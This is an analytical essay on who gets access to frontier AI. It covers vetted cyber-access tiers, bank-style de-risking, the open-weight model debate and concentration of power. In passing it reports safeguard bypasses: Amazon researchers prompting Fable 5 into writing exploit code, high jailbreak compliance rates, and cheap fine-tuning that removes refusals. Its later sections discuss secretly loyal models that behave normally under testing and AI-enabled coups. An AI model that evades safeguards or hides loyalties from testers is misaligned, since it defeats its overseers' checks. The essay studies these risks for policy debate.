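Anthropic's top tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and the Glasswing members moved into it. The middle tier covers simulated attacks on ordinary systems and allows up to 75 users per organisation. A security firm can qualify for the middle tier with one recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A firm without such a credit must have existed for a year and employ at least two certified testers.

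Anyone Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, and users can report a block that they think is mistaken. Anthropic handles both itself, and can also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Google's published terms describe no appeal. OpenAI tells prospective partners that expressing interest does not guarantee a place or access to a model. These terms matter little to researchers who get prompt approval, as some do. AppSec Santa (2026) describes one whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But the terms matter a great deal to a firm that competes with the supplier or has criticised it, since it would have to ask the same supplier to reconsider.

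### Which attackers vetting stops

Vetting works best against people with little skill who depend on anonymity. An amateur extortionist who has to send Anthropic a passport, and perhaps a live selfie, leaves a record that can help the police find him. He can still use the public version, but he has to get past its safeguards.

An identity check confirms who a customer is but is much weaker evidence of what they intend. Aum Shinrikyo was a legally registered religious organisation and bought chemicals through front companies, which would have had real addresses and registration numbers. Anthropic's demand for a record of security work would have been a bigger obstacle to the cult than the company's identity checks. A criminal employee of an approved firm would pass both.

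Stolen accounts are a larger problem, because every new member gives thieves another target. Suppose that each approved organisation has a 1 per cent chance in any year that an attacker takes over one of its accounts, and that these events are independent. The chance of at least one such theft among n organisations is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent with 50 members and 87 per cent with 200. The real rate is unknown, but wider access makes a leak more likely, which gives the companies a security reason to keep their lists short.

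They can also make each theft less useful. Anthropic requires several forms of proof at login, and even in its lowest tier members must replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a thief can use a stolen key for a week at most. From 15 December 2026 that tier no longer allows long-lived keys. The company also keeps records of what members do, by default for 30 days in the case of Mythos, so it has a chance to notice the thief and close the account, neither of which it could do if someone stole the model's weights.

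Other attackers will simply wait for a downloadable model to catch up, so vetting delays them by only about half a year.

### What banks did when they had to know their customers

Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with the rules for banks. American law requires banks to identify their customers, assess the risk each one poses, and report suspicious activity. A bank that fails to do so can be liable for what criminals did with the money, and "willful blindness" is no defence.

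For years the banks largely ignored the duty to report. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce it between 1972 and 1985, and that reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston. Later penalties were far larger, including the $1.9 billion HSBC agreed to pay in 2012 over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. Many banks then concluded that whole categories of customer were not worth the risk and closed their accounts, a practice bankers call de-risking.

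The calculation is easy to follow. A bank keeps a customer only if

R > C + p × F

where R is the yearly income from the customer, C is the cost of checking them, p is the chance that they bring a penalty on the bank, and F is the size of the penalty. Suppose that a small money-transfer shop brings in $2,000 a year and costs $1,500 to check, and that there is one chance in 100,000 of a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $1,000, so the bank loses $500 a year and closes the account. A large company that brings in $500,000 stays, even if both the checks and the risk are ten times greater, because together they come to only $25,000. The bank cannot find out which small shops are honest without paying for the checks, so it drops them all.

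Money-transfer firms, charities working in war zones and small foreign banks were among those that lost accounts. In February 2015 a Californian bank that handled most remittances from Somalis in the United States stopped serving the firms that sent them. Worldwide, the number of active correspondent banks, which make payments on behalf of banks in other countries, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Mergers and thin profits explain some of that fall. In a 2023 review, the US Treasury named profitability as the main reason banks dropped customers, and the cost of compliance is part of what makes a customer unprofitable.

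Cloud companies would have similar reasons to drop customers under a rule like the Commerce Department's, which covered foreign customers of any size. Some of the warning signs on Egan and Heim's list also describe many honest start-ups. A founder may still hold a post at a Chinese university, or an early investor may prefer to stay private. A cautious provider could turn all such start-ups away. Under a high threshold, though, each customer who faces a check is spending tens of millions of dollars, so a provider would have little reason to drop one to save a few thousand on paperwork.

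Model suppliers do not face the liability that banks do, and at present they seem willing to serve small customers. Anthropic, for example, aims to decide on requests for defensive access within two days, for individuals as well as companies. If a law made suppliers liable for what approved users did, independent researchers with monthly subscriptions would be the first customers to cost more than they brought in.

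### What the leaders gain

Identity checks have a cost per customer and fixed costs for staff, software and legal advice. If the fixed costs were $2 million a year, a cloud provider with revenue of $20 million would spend a tenth of it on them. Amazon, whose cloud division has revenue of over $100 billion a year, would spend less than 0.002 per cent of that. Egan and Heim argue that their scheme would not be onerous because the affected providers are so well resourced. They are right about their own version, which does not cover small providers. They also cite an estimate that financial firms spent $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022, which shows how much such a system can cost once it covers everyone.

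Large organisations also entered the trusted-access programmes first. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Smaller rivals had to wait about six months before Anthropic took general applications for Mythos. They can now use the model to do security work for clients, if Anthropic approves the service, but they cannot sell a product that lets customers query the model themselves. It is unknown whether the delay lost them any customers. Google's programme favours its own cloud business, since applicants have to go through a Google Cloud account team.

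The checks also give suppliers information about their rivals. A start-up that trains on Google's cloud already shows Google, a competitor, how much computation it uses. Under Egan and Heim's scheme it would also have to tell Google who owns it and what it is building, before the model exists. If providers shared information to catch evasion, they would be sharing information about a common competitor, which is the kind of cooperation antitrust law is meant to prevent.

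Trusted access creates a similar problem with users. Applicants describe their security work to the supplier, which by default also stores what they type. Several of Anthropic's partners compete with it, and a log of their requests could expose weaknesses in their software. Anthropic lets organisations that already have an exemption from data storage keep it, and plans to let eligible ones hold the records on their own systems. Individuals and small firms are less likely to have negotiated an exemption.

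### Repairing the software first

Defenders of early access reply that people can benefit from it without having an account. Much of the world's software relies on shared components, so one repair protects everyone who installs it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free program that many other programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. According to Anthropic, the maintainers have fixed both. In the first weeks, the initial fifty or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated serious or critical.

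This is a strong argument for admitting maintainers of shared software before anyone else. If Anthropic had released the model to everybody in April, attackers could have searched the same code at the same time, and they need only one unrepaired flaw. The argument is weaker for a company that uses the model to improve a security product it sells, because its customers benefit but those of its excluded competitors do not. Admitting maintainers first also does little for a small firm with its own code, because no launch partner will look for flaws in that code. The firm has to rely on the public models or apply for access itself.

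Wiz, a security company that scans public infrastructure for free, used Gemini 4 Argon to examine healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. The model found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive personal information. Earlier frontier models had missed it. Google announced the discovery but did not say whether the flaw had been fixed.

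## Restrictions on open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer vet who uses it or control what they use it for, so people who worry about misuse often want some limit on publication. Those who worry about concentrated power often oppose such limits, because neither a company nor a government can switch off a model that others have already downloaded.

### The case for restriction

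Developers cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. If a developer discovers that its closed model helps people to make weapons, it can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model keep their copies. Even the technology companies that defended open weights in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

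Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 5 per cent chance of containing an undetected dangerous ability that would cause $100 million of harm a month. Someone discovers the ability after three months, and another downloadable model would have it after twelve months anyway. The developer of a closed model could withdraw it after three months, limiting the harm to $300 million, whereas an open model would cause $1.2 billion of harm over the twelve months. Given the 5 per cent chance, being unable to withdraw the model has an expected cost of $45 million. If another open model would catch up after only four months, the expected cost falls to $5 million. Irreversibility therefore matters most for a model well ahead of anything people can already download.

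Users can also remove the safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, so further training on examples of compliance can reverse it. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House select committee on China, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from one of the strongest open-weight models at a few thousand dollars of computing.

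The publisher of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it. When a criminal runs the model on his own machine, the publisher has no account to close and no usage records to give the police.

### The case against restriction

Outside researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings, change one part and observe the effect, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. With a closed model, they see only its answers, and the supplier may alter or retire it at any time.

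Defenders of computer networks sometimes need the same freedom. In July 2026, AI agents that later turned out to be OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers.

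Open weights also lower prices. Any company with enough hardware can offer an open-weight model to customers, so hosts compete and push the price towards the cost of computing. American closed models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese open ones, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). That is the largest difference, not a typical one, but even a much smaller gap matters to a business that makes millions of requests a day.

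The third benefit is independence from a few suppliers. In June 2026 the US government used an unpublished letter requiring export licences to make Anthropic cut off foreign users. The cutoff would not have affected a hospital or ministry running an open-weight model on its own machines. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that at a G7 lunch that month the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about what would happen if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, says open models remain important for regulated work and for analysing sensitive data.

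Once a model's weights are public, nobody can take the model away from a hospital or a criminal. No rule can preserve that permanent access for the hospital and remove it for the criminal, so the choice of whether to restrict a particular release depends on how much extra harm it would do.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor identifies a specific threat, assesses the existing risk and defences without the open model, then looks for evidence of how much risk the model adds and how easily defenders could respond. They concluded that existing research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

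Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 attempted attacks succeed with existing tools, and 32 would succeed if attackers also had a new model. The model's marginal risk is the two additional successes per 1,000 attempts, so attributing all 32 to the model would overstate its effect by a factor of 16.

A cyber example from late 2026 shows how the baseline changes the answer. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer reported in September that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete attacks on its own at about the level of Mythos Preview. The model was evidently GLM-5.3. The committee's foreword doesn't name the developer, which presumably competes with Zhipu, and the claim implies a lag of five months, slightly shorter than Epoch AI's estimate. Still, an attacker without vetted access had no other downloadable model as strong. The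 marginal risk was probably considerable for well-defended software such as Firefox, which GLM-5.3 could attack cheaply.

It was probably smaller for badly defended targets. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for simulating cyberattacks, running on a DeepSeek model. If that account is right, a model well short of the best was already enough. The case shows that open-weight models can help criminals do serious damage, but it also suggests that stopping GLM-5.3 would not have protected those banks.

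The clearest published test for biology is one OpenAI ran on the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained it further on tasks related to making biological threats and gave it a web browser. On tests of relevant knowledge and problem-solving, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. It showed at most a small gain over other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was low enough and published the weights.

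The procedure is the right one for an open model because it measures what a determined user could turn the model into, rather than how it behaves at release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and none of the tests involved laboratory work. The result also applies only to the models available for download in August 2025.

Because of that dependence on the date, risk can build up over a series of releases that each pass the test. If an attacker starts with a 1 per cent chance of success and each new open model raises that chance by a tenth, every release passes a test that allows small increases, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 per cent. An authority could instead measure each model against a fixed date, but it would then sometimes block a model whose abilities were already available elsewhere, which would protect nobody. The rolling baseline is better for deciding on a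 single release, and the fixed one for deciding how much to spend on vaccines and repairs.

Developers may also be able to train models without the dangerous ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of several small models. The models resisted learning the missing material even after 300 million tokens of further training on it. A user could still supply the information in a prompt, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for a much larger model. Even so, it is the best answer so far to the objection that users can strip away any safeguard, because the model has less dangerous knowledge for them to uncover.

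### Whether open weights disperse power

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that openness leaves the main sources of power where they were, because building and running AI at scale still requires computing, data and labour that few companies have. They accept that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a system, but dispute the assumption, common among defenders of open weights, that publishing a model takes power away from the leading companies. Meta and Google also created the most widely used open-source software for building models, so outsiders' work fits easily into the companies' own products. Companies can cite openness when they ask lawmakers for exemptions.

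A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte, so running it requires at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting those chips continuously at $2.50 an hour each costs about $285,000 a year. A hospital group or a small country could pay that, but an individual would have to use a smaller model. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, which most firms would have to rent from the large cloud companies.

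Open weights therefore spread the use of a model more widely than the ability to make the next one, and the publisher can stop releasing new models at any time. The House committee reports that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If releases stopped, existing users would keep the models they had, but these would soon be out of date.

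Open weights make users less dependent on a single company, so the critique goes too far if it implies that nothing changes. A business that can move to another host, or to its own servers, can refuse a price rise. A company cannot punish a journalist or an opposition party by cutting off access if they run their own copy. But none of these users would gain anything like the capability of a state with data centres and unreleased models, so open weights provide a limited check on the people who control AI.

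Open-weight models also remove a check on governments, which is the supplier's ability to refuse. Anthropic was able to obstruct the US Department of Defense because the department needed its model and its consent. A ministry that runs an open-weight model to sort through citizens' messages needs no supplier's permission, and no supplier will notice. For a small authoritarian state that could never train a strong model, using open weights may be the easiest way to get one.

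### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

These arguments became a public dispute after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model performed nearly as well as the leading American models, and its release prompted the joint letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories urged the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, and address unlawful copying of closed models through targeted rules. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

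The 24 July version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and the total had passed 270 by 3 August. Many signatories would gain if open models remained legal and popular.

| Signatory | Main business | What it gains from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | More companies buy or rent chips to run their own models |
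| Microsoft, Google, Amazon | Cloud computing and other services, including AI models | Income from hosting models that others have built |
| Meta, Mistral | Advertising (Meta), AI models (Mistral) | Freedom to publish models of their own |
| DoorDash | Food delivery | Cheaper models for its internal work |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed AI models | Less clear, since cheap open models compete with its own |

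The State of AI calls the group "a coalition of interests" but points out that this does not make the group's argument wrong. It also names Mozilla and the Linux Foundation as non-profits without a commercial stake. That is only partly true of the Linux Foundation, which gets much of its money from corporate members.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

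His main fear is an authoritarian government that builds stronger models than the United States and uses them for military dominance or repression. Whether such a government publishes the weights makes no difference, and the most dangerous model might be one it kept secret. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He concedes that open weights probably make this worse, but points out that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

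Amodei proposes stricter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He admits that the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He thinks China could agree to tests for biological weapons, since a pandemic would hurt it too.

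Both documents oppose a general ban and want targeted action against improper copying, but they disagree about who should have to produce evidence, and when. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants testing before release. Waiting for harm is reasonable for ordinary software because the maker can issue a fix. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that others have already downloaded, so waiting means accepting the first harm and perhaps many repetitions of it.

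Amodei also disputes the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. He worries that a capable model could soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The 2025 test of gpt-oss gives this forecast little support. But the letter also gives no evidence that wide access helps defenders against biological attacks, and its comparison with open-source software fits cyberattacks much better.

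The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Anthropic's reported lobbying need not contradict Amodei's statement, since limits on chips and distillation also restrict Chinese developers.

### Discouraging Chinese models without a ban

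OpenAI had asked for limits on Chinese models well before the letter. In its March 2025 advice to the White House on a national AI plan, it described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese-made models that violate users' privacy and create security risks. As worded, the ban would not have covered Chinese models without those faults, but OpenAI stood to gain from any such rule.

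The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cites an Axios report that by July 2026 officials had considered options including sanctions on Chinese developers, security warnings, and an executive order that would make American companies hosting Chinese models meet security requirements and bear liability.

Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, predicted that the government would rely on fear, uncertainty and doubt. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote. He warned against frightening the largest cloud companies, since start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers", and he thought there was a "happy middle ground". The remark, which reads as much like advice as prediction, led to a quarrel with David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, over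 using official warnings in place of a ban.

Warnings are easier to reverse than a ban and leave researchers free to use the models, but they avoid the checks that apply to a ban. A bank that drops a Chinese model because of a vague official remark has no rule to challenge in court, and officials never have to show that the model is dangerous. Ball's employer would probably win some of the bank's business.

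On 4 August, officials told American companies that the White House's voluntary safety-testing framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A voluntary framework could not have compelled Chinese developers to take part, but the exemption meant that closed American models might wait for a review while open Chinese ones were released without one.

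The firmest federal action concerns the government's own purchases. In October the Department of Homeland Security published an order removing DeepSeek products from civilian agencies. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* dates the order to 24 July, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. The department cited the storage of data in China and possible security flaws. CyberScoop notes that some of the department's concerns could also apply to American models. Storage in China is not a concern when an agency downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers. Hidden instructions in the model would still be a risk, but nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese model contains a backdoor planted by the state.

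Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek. None of this restricts private users. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in mid-November officials were also considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. At that point the government had not punished any Chinese AI company over its models. On 16 November it restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

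Four days later the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published their report. They want to extend the federal ban from DeepSeek to Chinese models in general and to contractors, and to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models. Uren supports that programme but calls the report's account of the risks "a bit handwavy", since every AI system may have flaws that ordinary tests miss. The South Korean attacks do not support the proposed bans either, because a federal purchasing rule would not have affected the attacker.

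### Five tools and the small open developer

Each of these measures would have a different effect on a small American company that publishes its weights. Suppose it has spent $5 million training a model and earns its income by hosting the model and adapting it for customers.

A ban on publishing weights would end that business. The company could sell closed access instead, but it would then compete with OpenAI and Google without their distribution or reputation. In the entry condition V > T + K, the expected profit V would collapse while the training cost T stayed the same. A ban on Chinese models alone would remove the company's cheapest rivals, but it could also remove the model the company had built on. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on Chinese models.

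A release test costs money and time, but one with a capability or compute threshold would usually exempt a $5 million project. If the test did apply, it would be harder for an open developer than a closed one, because the examiner would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, as OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss. Two models with identical abilities could get different results, because the closed one could pass with the help of its filters. This difference is justified as protection against misuse, since filters do stop some people. But it also gives developers with dangerous models a reason to stay closed, and the leading companies are already closed.

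Liability would make a developer pay for harm that others do with its model. The developer of a closed model can reduce the risk by watching for abuse, while an open developer can do little after release. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a $100 million claim. A large company would expect to lose $1 million a year. A company with assets of $5 million can't lose more than that, so it would expect to lose only $50,000 a year, and the threat might hardly change what it does. If the law required insurance for the full amount, the premium would exceed $1 million a year, more than a fifth of the small company's assets, which might shut it out of the market.

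Making the hosts liable would have a similar effect. A cloud company earns little from an obscure model and would be tempted to drop it, much as banks dropped small money-transfer firms.

Under a procurement rule, a company can still publish its models but can lose government customers. The DeepSeek order covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and contractors must look for them and report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A small developer would have to know the origins of every model it had adapted. That is manageable for one banned firm but would be much harder if Congress added Alibaba, whose Qwen family alone has more than 150,000 derivatives on Hugging Face.

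Soft warnings impose no paperwork, so K appears to be zero. Their cost comes through V, because cautious customers stay away and the developer can't predict which model an official will criticise next. A large supplier can send lawyers and engineers to reassure a bank, while a company of twenty people may lose the sale. But if the warnings mention only Chinese models, a small developer that trained its own model from scratch may gain some of the customers who leave them.

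### Displacement to foreign models

None of these tools, if only the United States adopts it, prevents a Chinese developer from publishing weights. A rule against American releases would therefore send some users abroad. Let H be the harm that people would have done with the American model, d the share of that misuse that moves to foreign models, and r the harm done there compared with the harm the same people would have done with the American one. The change in harm is

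H × (d × r − 1)

If restricting open-weight models moves 90 per cent of their misuse to foreign models that are equally useful to attackers, and stops the rest, harm falls by only 10 per cent. If the foreign models are 20 per cent more harmful, harm rises by 8 per cent.

They may be more harmful in the hands of casual users. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, in which the company's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. The difference matters less for a skilled attacker, who would remove the safeguards anyway, and r is probably close to 1. Openness alone does not explain the weakness, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted attempts by outsiders to take over an AI agent at least as well as every DeepSeek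 model in the same study.

Users have already begun moving to Chinese models without any American restriction. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, 60 per cent of American requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. The House committees warn that such data may understate the use of these models, because OpenRouter doesn't record use by companies that run them privately. The data may also overstate their share of the whole market, since large businesses often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

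Restricting Chinese models inside the United States would push users toward American developers. Some would move to open-weight models from Meta, Nvidia and others, which Uren considers weaker, and others would pay more for closed models. Airbnb told the House investigators that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility", so switching to them would do more than raise its costs. The Decoder points out that restrictions would protect the dominance of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Attackers would still download whichever models they wanted.

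In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so a limit on American releases alone would have kept little capability from attackers. Such a limit would prevent much more misuse if an American developer were about to publish a model far ahead of every foreign one. Few attackers could then find a substitute, and defenders would gain time until a foreign developer caught up.

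## From few developers to concentrated power, and the role of the state

The critics' third premise is that power becomes harder to check when fewer companies can build competitive models. Market concentration alone does not establish this. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and airlines may pay more as a result, but courts and elections work as they did before. The critics need to explain why control of AI would give its owners more power over other people than control of aircraft factories does.

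### What AI labour changes

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described one way AI could concentrate power when Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025. Anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. Hadshar expects AI eventually to do most or all human work. A small group could then carry out enormous projects without anyone else's agreement, using AI systems that follow its instructions.

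If an illegal surveillance programme needs 10,000 staff, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it, exposure is almost certain. If AI systems do the work and 20 people supervise them, the chance of exposure falls to about 2 per cent.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, examines how this danger could arise suddenly. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. A company executive could train a model to be secretly loyal to him while behaving normally in tests, then supply it to ministries and armed forces. Secret loyalties would be hard to remove if companies used each model to build the next, because a loyal model could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy.

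Citizens could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Workers can strike, and governments depend on their taxes. If AI does the work, a government can live on revenue from AI companies, much as some autocracies live on oil, and has less reason to care what its citizens want. AI would also let rich people turn money into labour much faster. A billionaire today has to find willing people with the right skills, and very large organisations become hard to manage. With AI, they could immediately buy more copies of a capable worker, as long as they could get the chips.

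Hadshar imagines a country like the United States still holding elections, but with parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies, and voters picking whoever offers the best state handouts. A small group would decide foreign policy and investment. People might not notice, because events would move so fast that they would need AI to filter the news. She worries more about journalists and the Supreme Court being misled than about the general public being misled.

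Nearly everyone would lose from such an outcome, including many people who are powerful now, so one would expect them to prevent it. Hadshar regards this as the strongest objection to her view, and replies that institutions may react too slowly, that wars or mass unemployment may distract people, and that high returns on investment may keep the wealthy content. These are reasons why resistance could fail, but they do not show that it would. She also says that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI never improved beyond its level when she was writing. Someone who expects AI to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity, as Kapoor and Narayanan do, can therefore accept her reasoning about AI labour and still reject the third premise.

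The number of developers also matters more for some of these dangers than for others.

| Danger | What it requires | Would more developers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce loyal to one leader | Control of an organisation that has replaced its staff with AI | Very little, because one supplier is enough |
| Secret loyalties | One model in many important institutions, with nobody able to inspect it | Yes, if the institutions use different suppliers |
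| Exclusive access | A model well ahead of everyone else's | Yes, if rivals are close behind |
| Loss of leverage by citizens | AI that replaces most paid work | Hardly, and competition might speed it up |

A rule that shuts out newcomers therefore makes secret loyalties and exclusive access more dangerous. It has little effect on the slower loss of leverage, because cheap AI labour would cause that loss however many companies sold it.

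### Why rival companies may not be enough

Competition limits what a company can charge and gives employees who object to a project somewhere else to work. It offers less protection to people outside the companies. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, a fairly broad set of companies and states ends up making the important decisions. They compete with one another, but elections still matter very little. Power within each organisation may also become more concentrated, as leaders replace employees with AI systems that follow their orders.

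The set of leading developers may also narrow. Hadshar compares a leading company's AI systems to millions of efficient workers who never stop, so a company with better AI may act as if it had grown ten or a hundred times larger while others stayed the same size. It could then analyse its rivals, turn public opinion against them or offer them deals. A slightly weaker rival can still expose or outbid the company, but a much weaker one may prefer to accept a deal.

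Competition can weaken a supplier's power to refuse a government. Suppose a government wants help with something that each company has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. With a single supplier, the government fails 80 per cent of the time. If five suppliers decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Having more developers therefore protects people better from an ambitious company than from an ambitious government.

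The leading American developers also answer to the same government. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes Altman as writing, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." Competition between the two companies did not help either resist.

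### The gap between internal and public models

How exclusive a company's access is depends partly on how long it uses a model before anyone else can. Let w be the months between the start of internal use and public release, and let D be the months in which the company's best model doubles in capability, measured for example by the length of the tasks it can complete. If the company keeps improving its models during the wait, insiders are ahead of the public by a factor of

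2^(w ÷ D)

If a company waits three months to release a model its staff already use, and capability doubles every four months, the staff's model is 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as capable as the public's. When the public's model can do ten hours of a skilled person's work, the staff's can do almost 17. A six-month wait gives a factor of 2.8, and a one-year wait gives 8. The factor stays constant as long as the wait and the doubling time do. But if staff use the newest model to speed up research and the doubling time falls to two months, even a three-month wait gives a factor of 2.8.

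Requiring approval before release increases w. A 90-day licensing procedure would leave the developer free to use the model itself for three months, unless the law restricted internal use too, and the arithmetic on start-ups and cash does not capture this drawback. A voluntary review has the same effect on a smaller scale. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the June order provided for 90 days of early access and the final text for 30. With a doubling time of four months, that change reduces the factor the review adds from about 1.7 to 1.2. Early access also shares the lead with the government and some operators of critical infrastructure, but officials then belong to the group that is ahead of everyone else.

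An advantage of 1.7 would not by itself let anyone overthrow a government. But the formula treats capability as continuous, while some abilities matter only above a certain level. If the public model almost breaks into a well-defended network and the internal one succeeds, the practical gap is much larger than 1.7. Insiders can also use a version without safeguards and decide how much of the company's hardware to give it.

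A three-month lead ends when the model is released, so anyone planning to exploit the lead would have to act quickly or postpone the release. Postponing is easier if nobody outside the company knows that the model exists. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview when it decided to withhold it, which let outsiders argue about the decision, but another company could have withheld a model without announcing it.

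### The directive of June 2026

The US government's order to Anthropic shows how quickly a state can act against a leading developer. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way round the safeguards on Fable, the version for general use. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

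On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for particular exports. The department regularly sends these letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one required a licence to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including people living in the United States on visas. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, and notes that the suspension could interrupt software that used Fable automatically, even where every user was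 American.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

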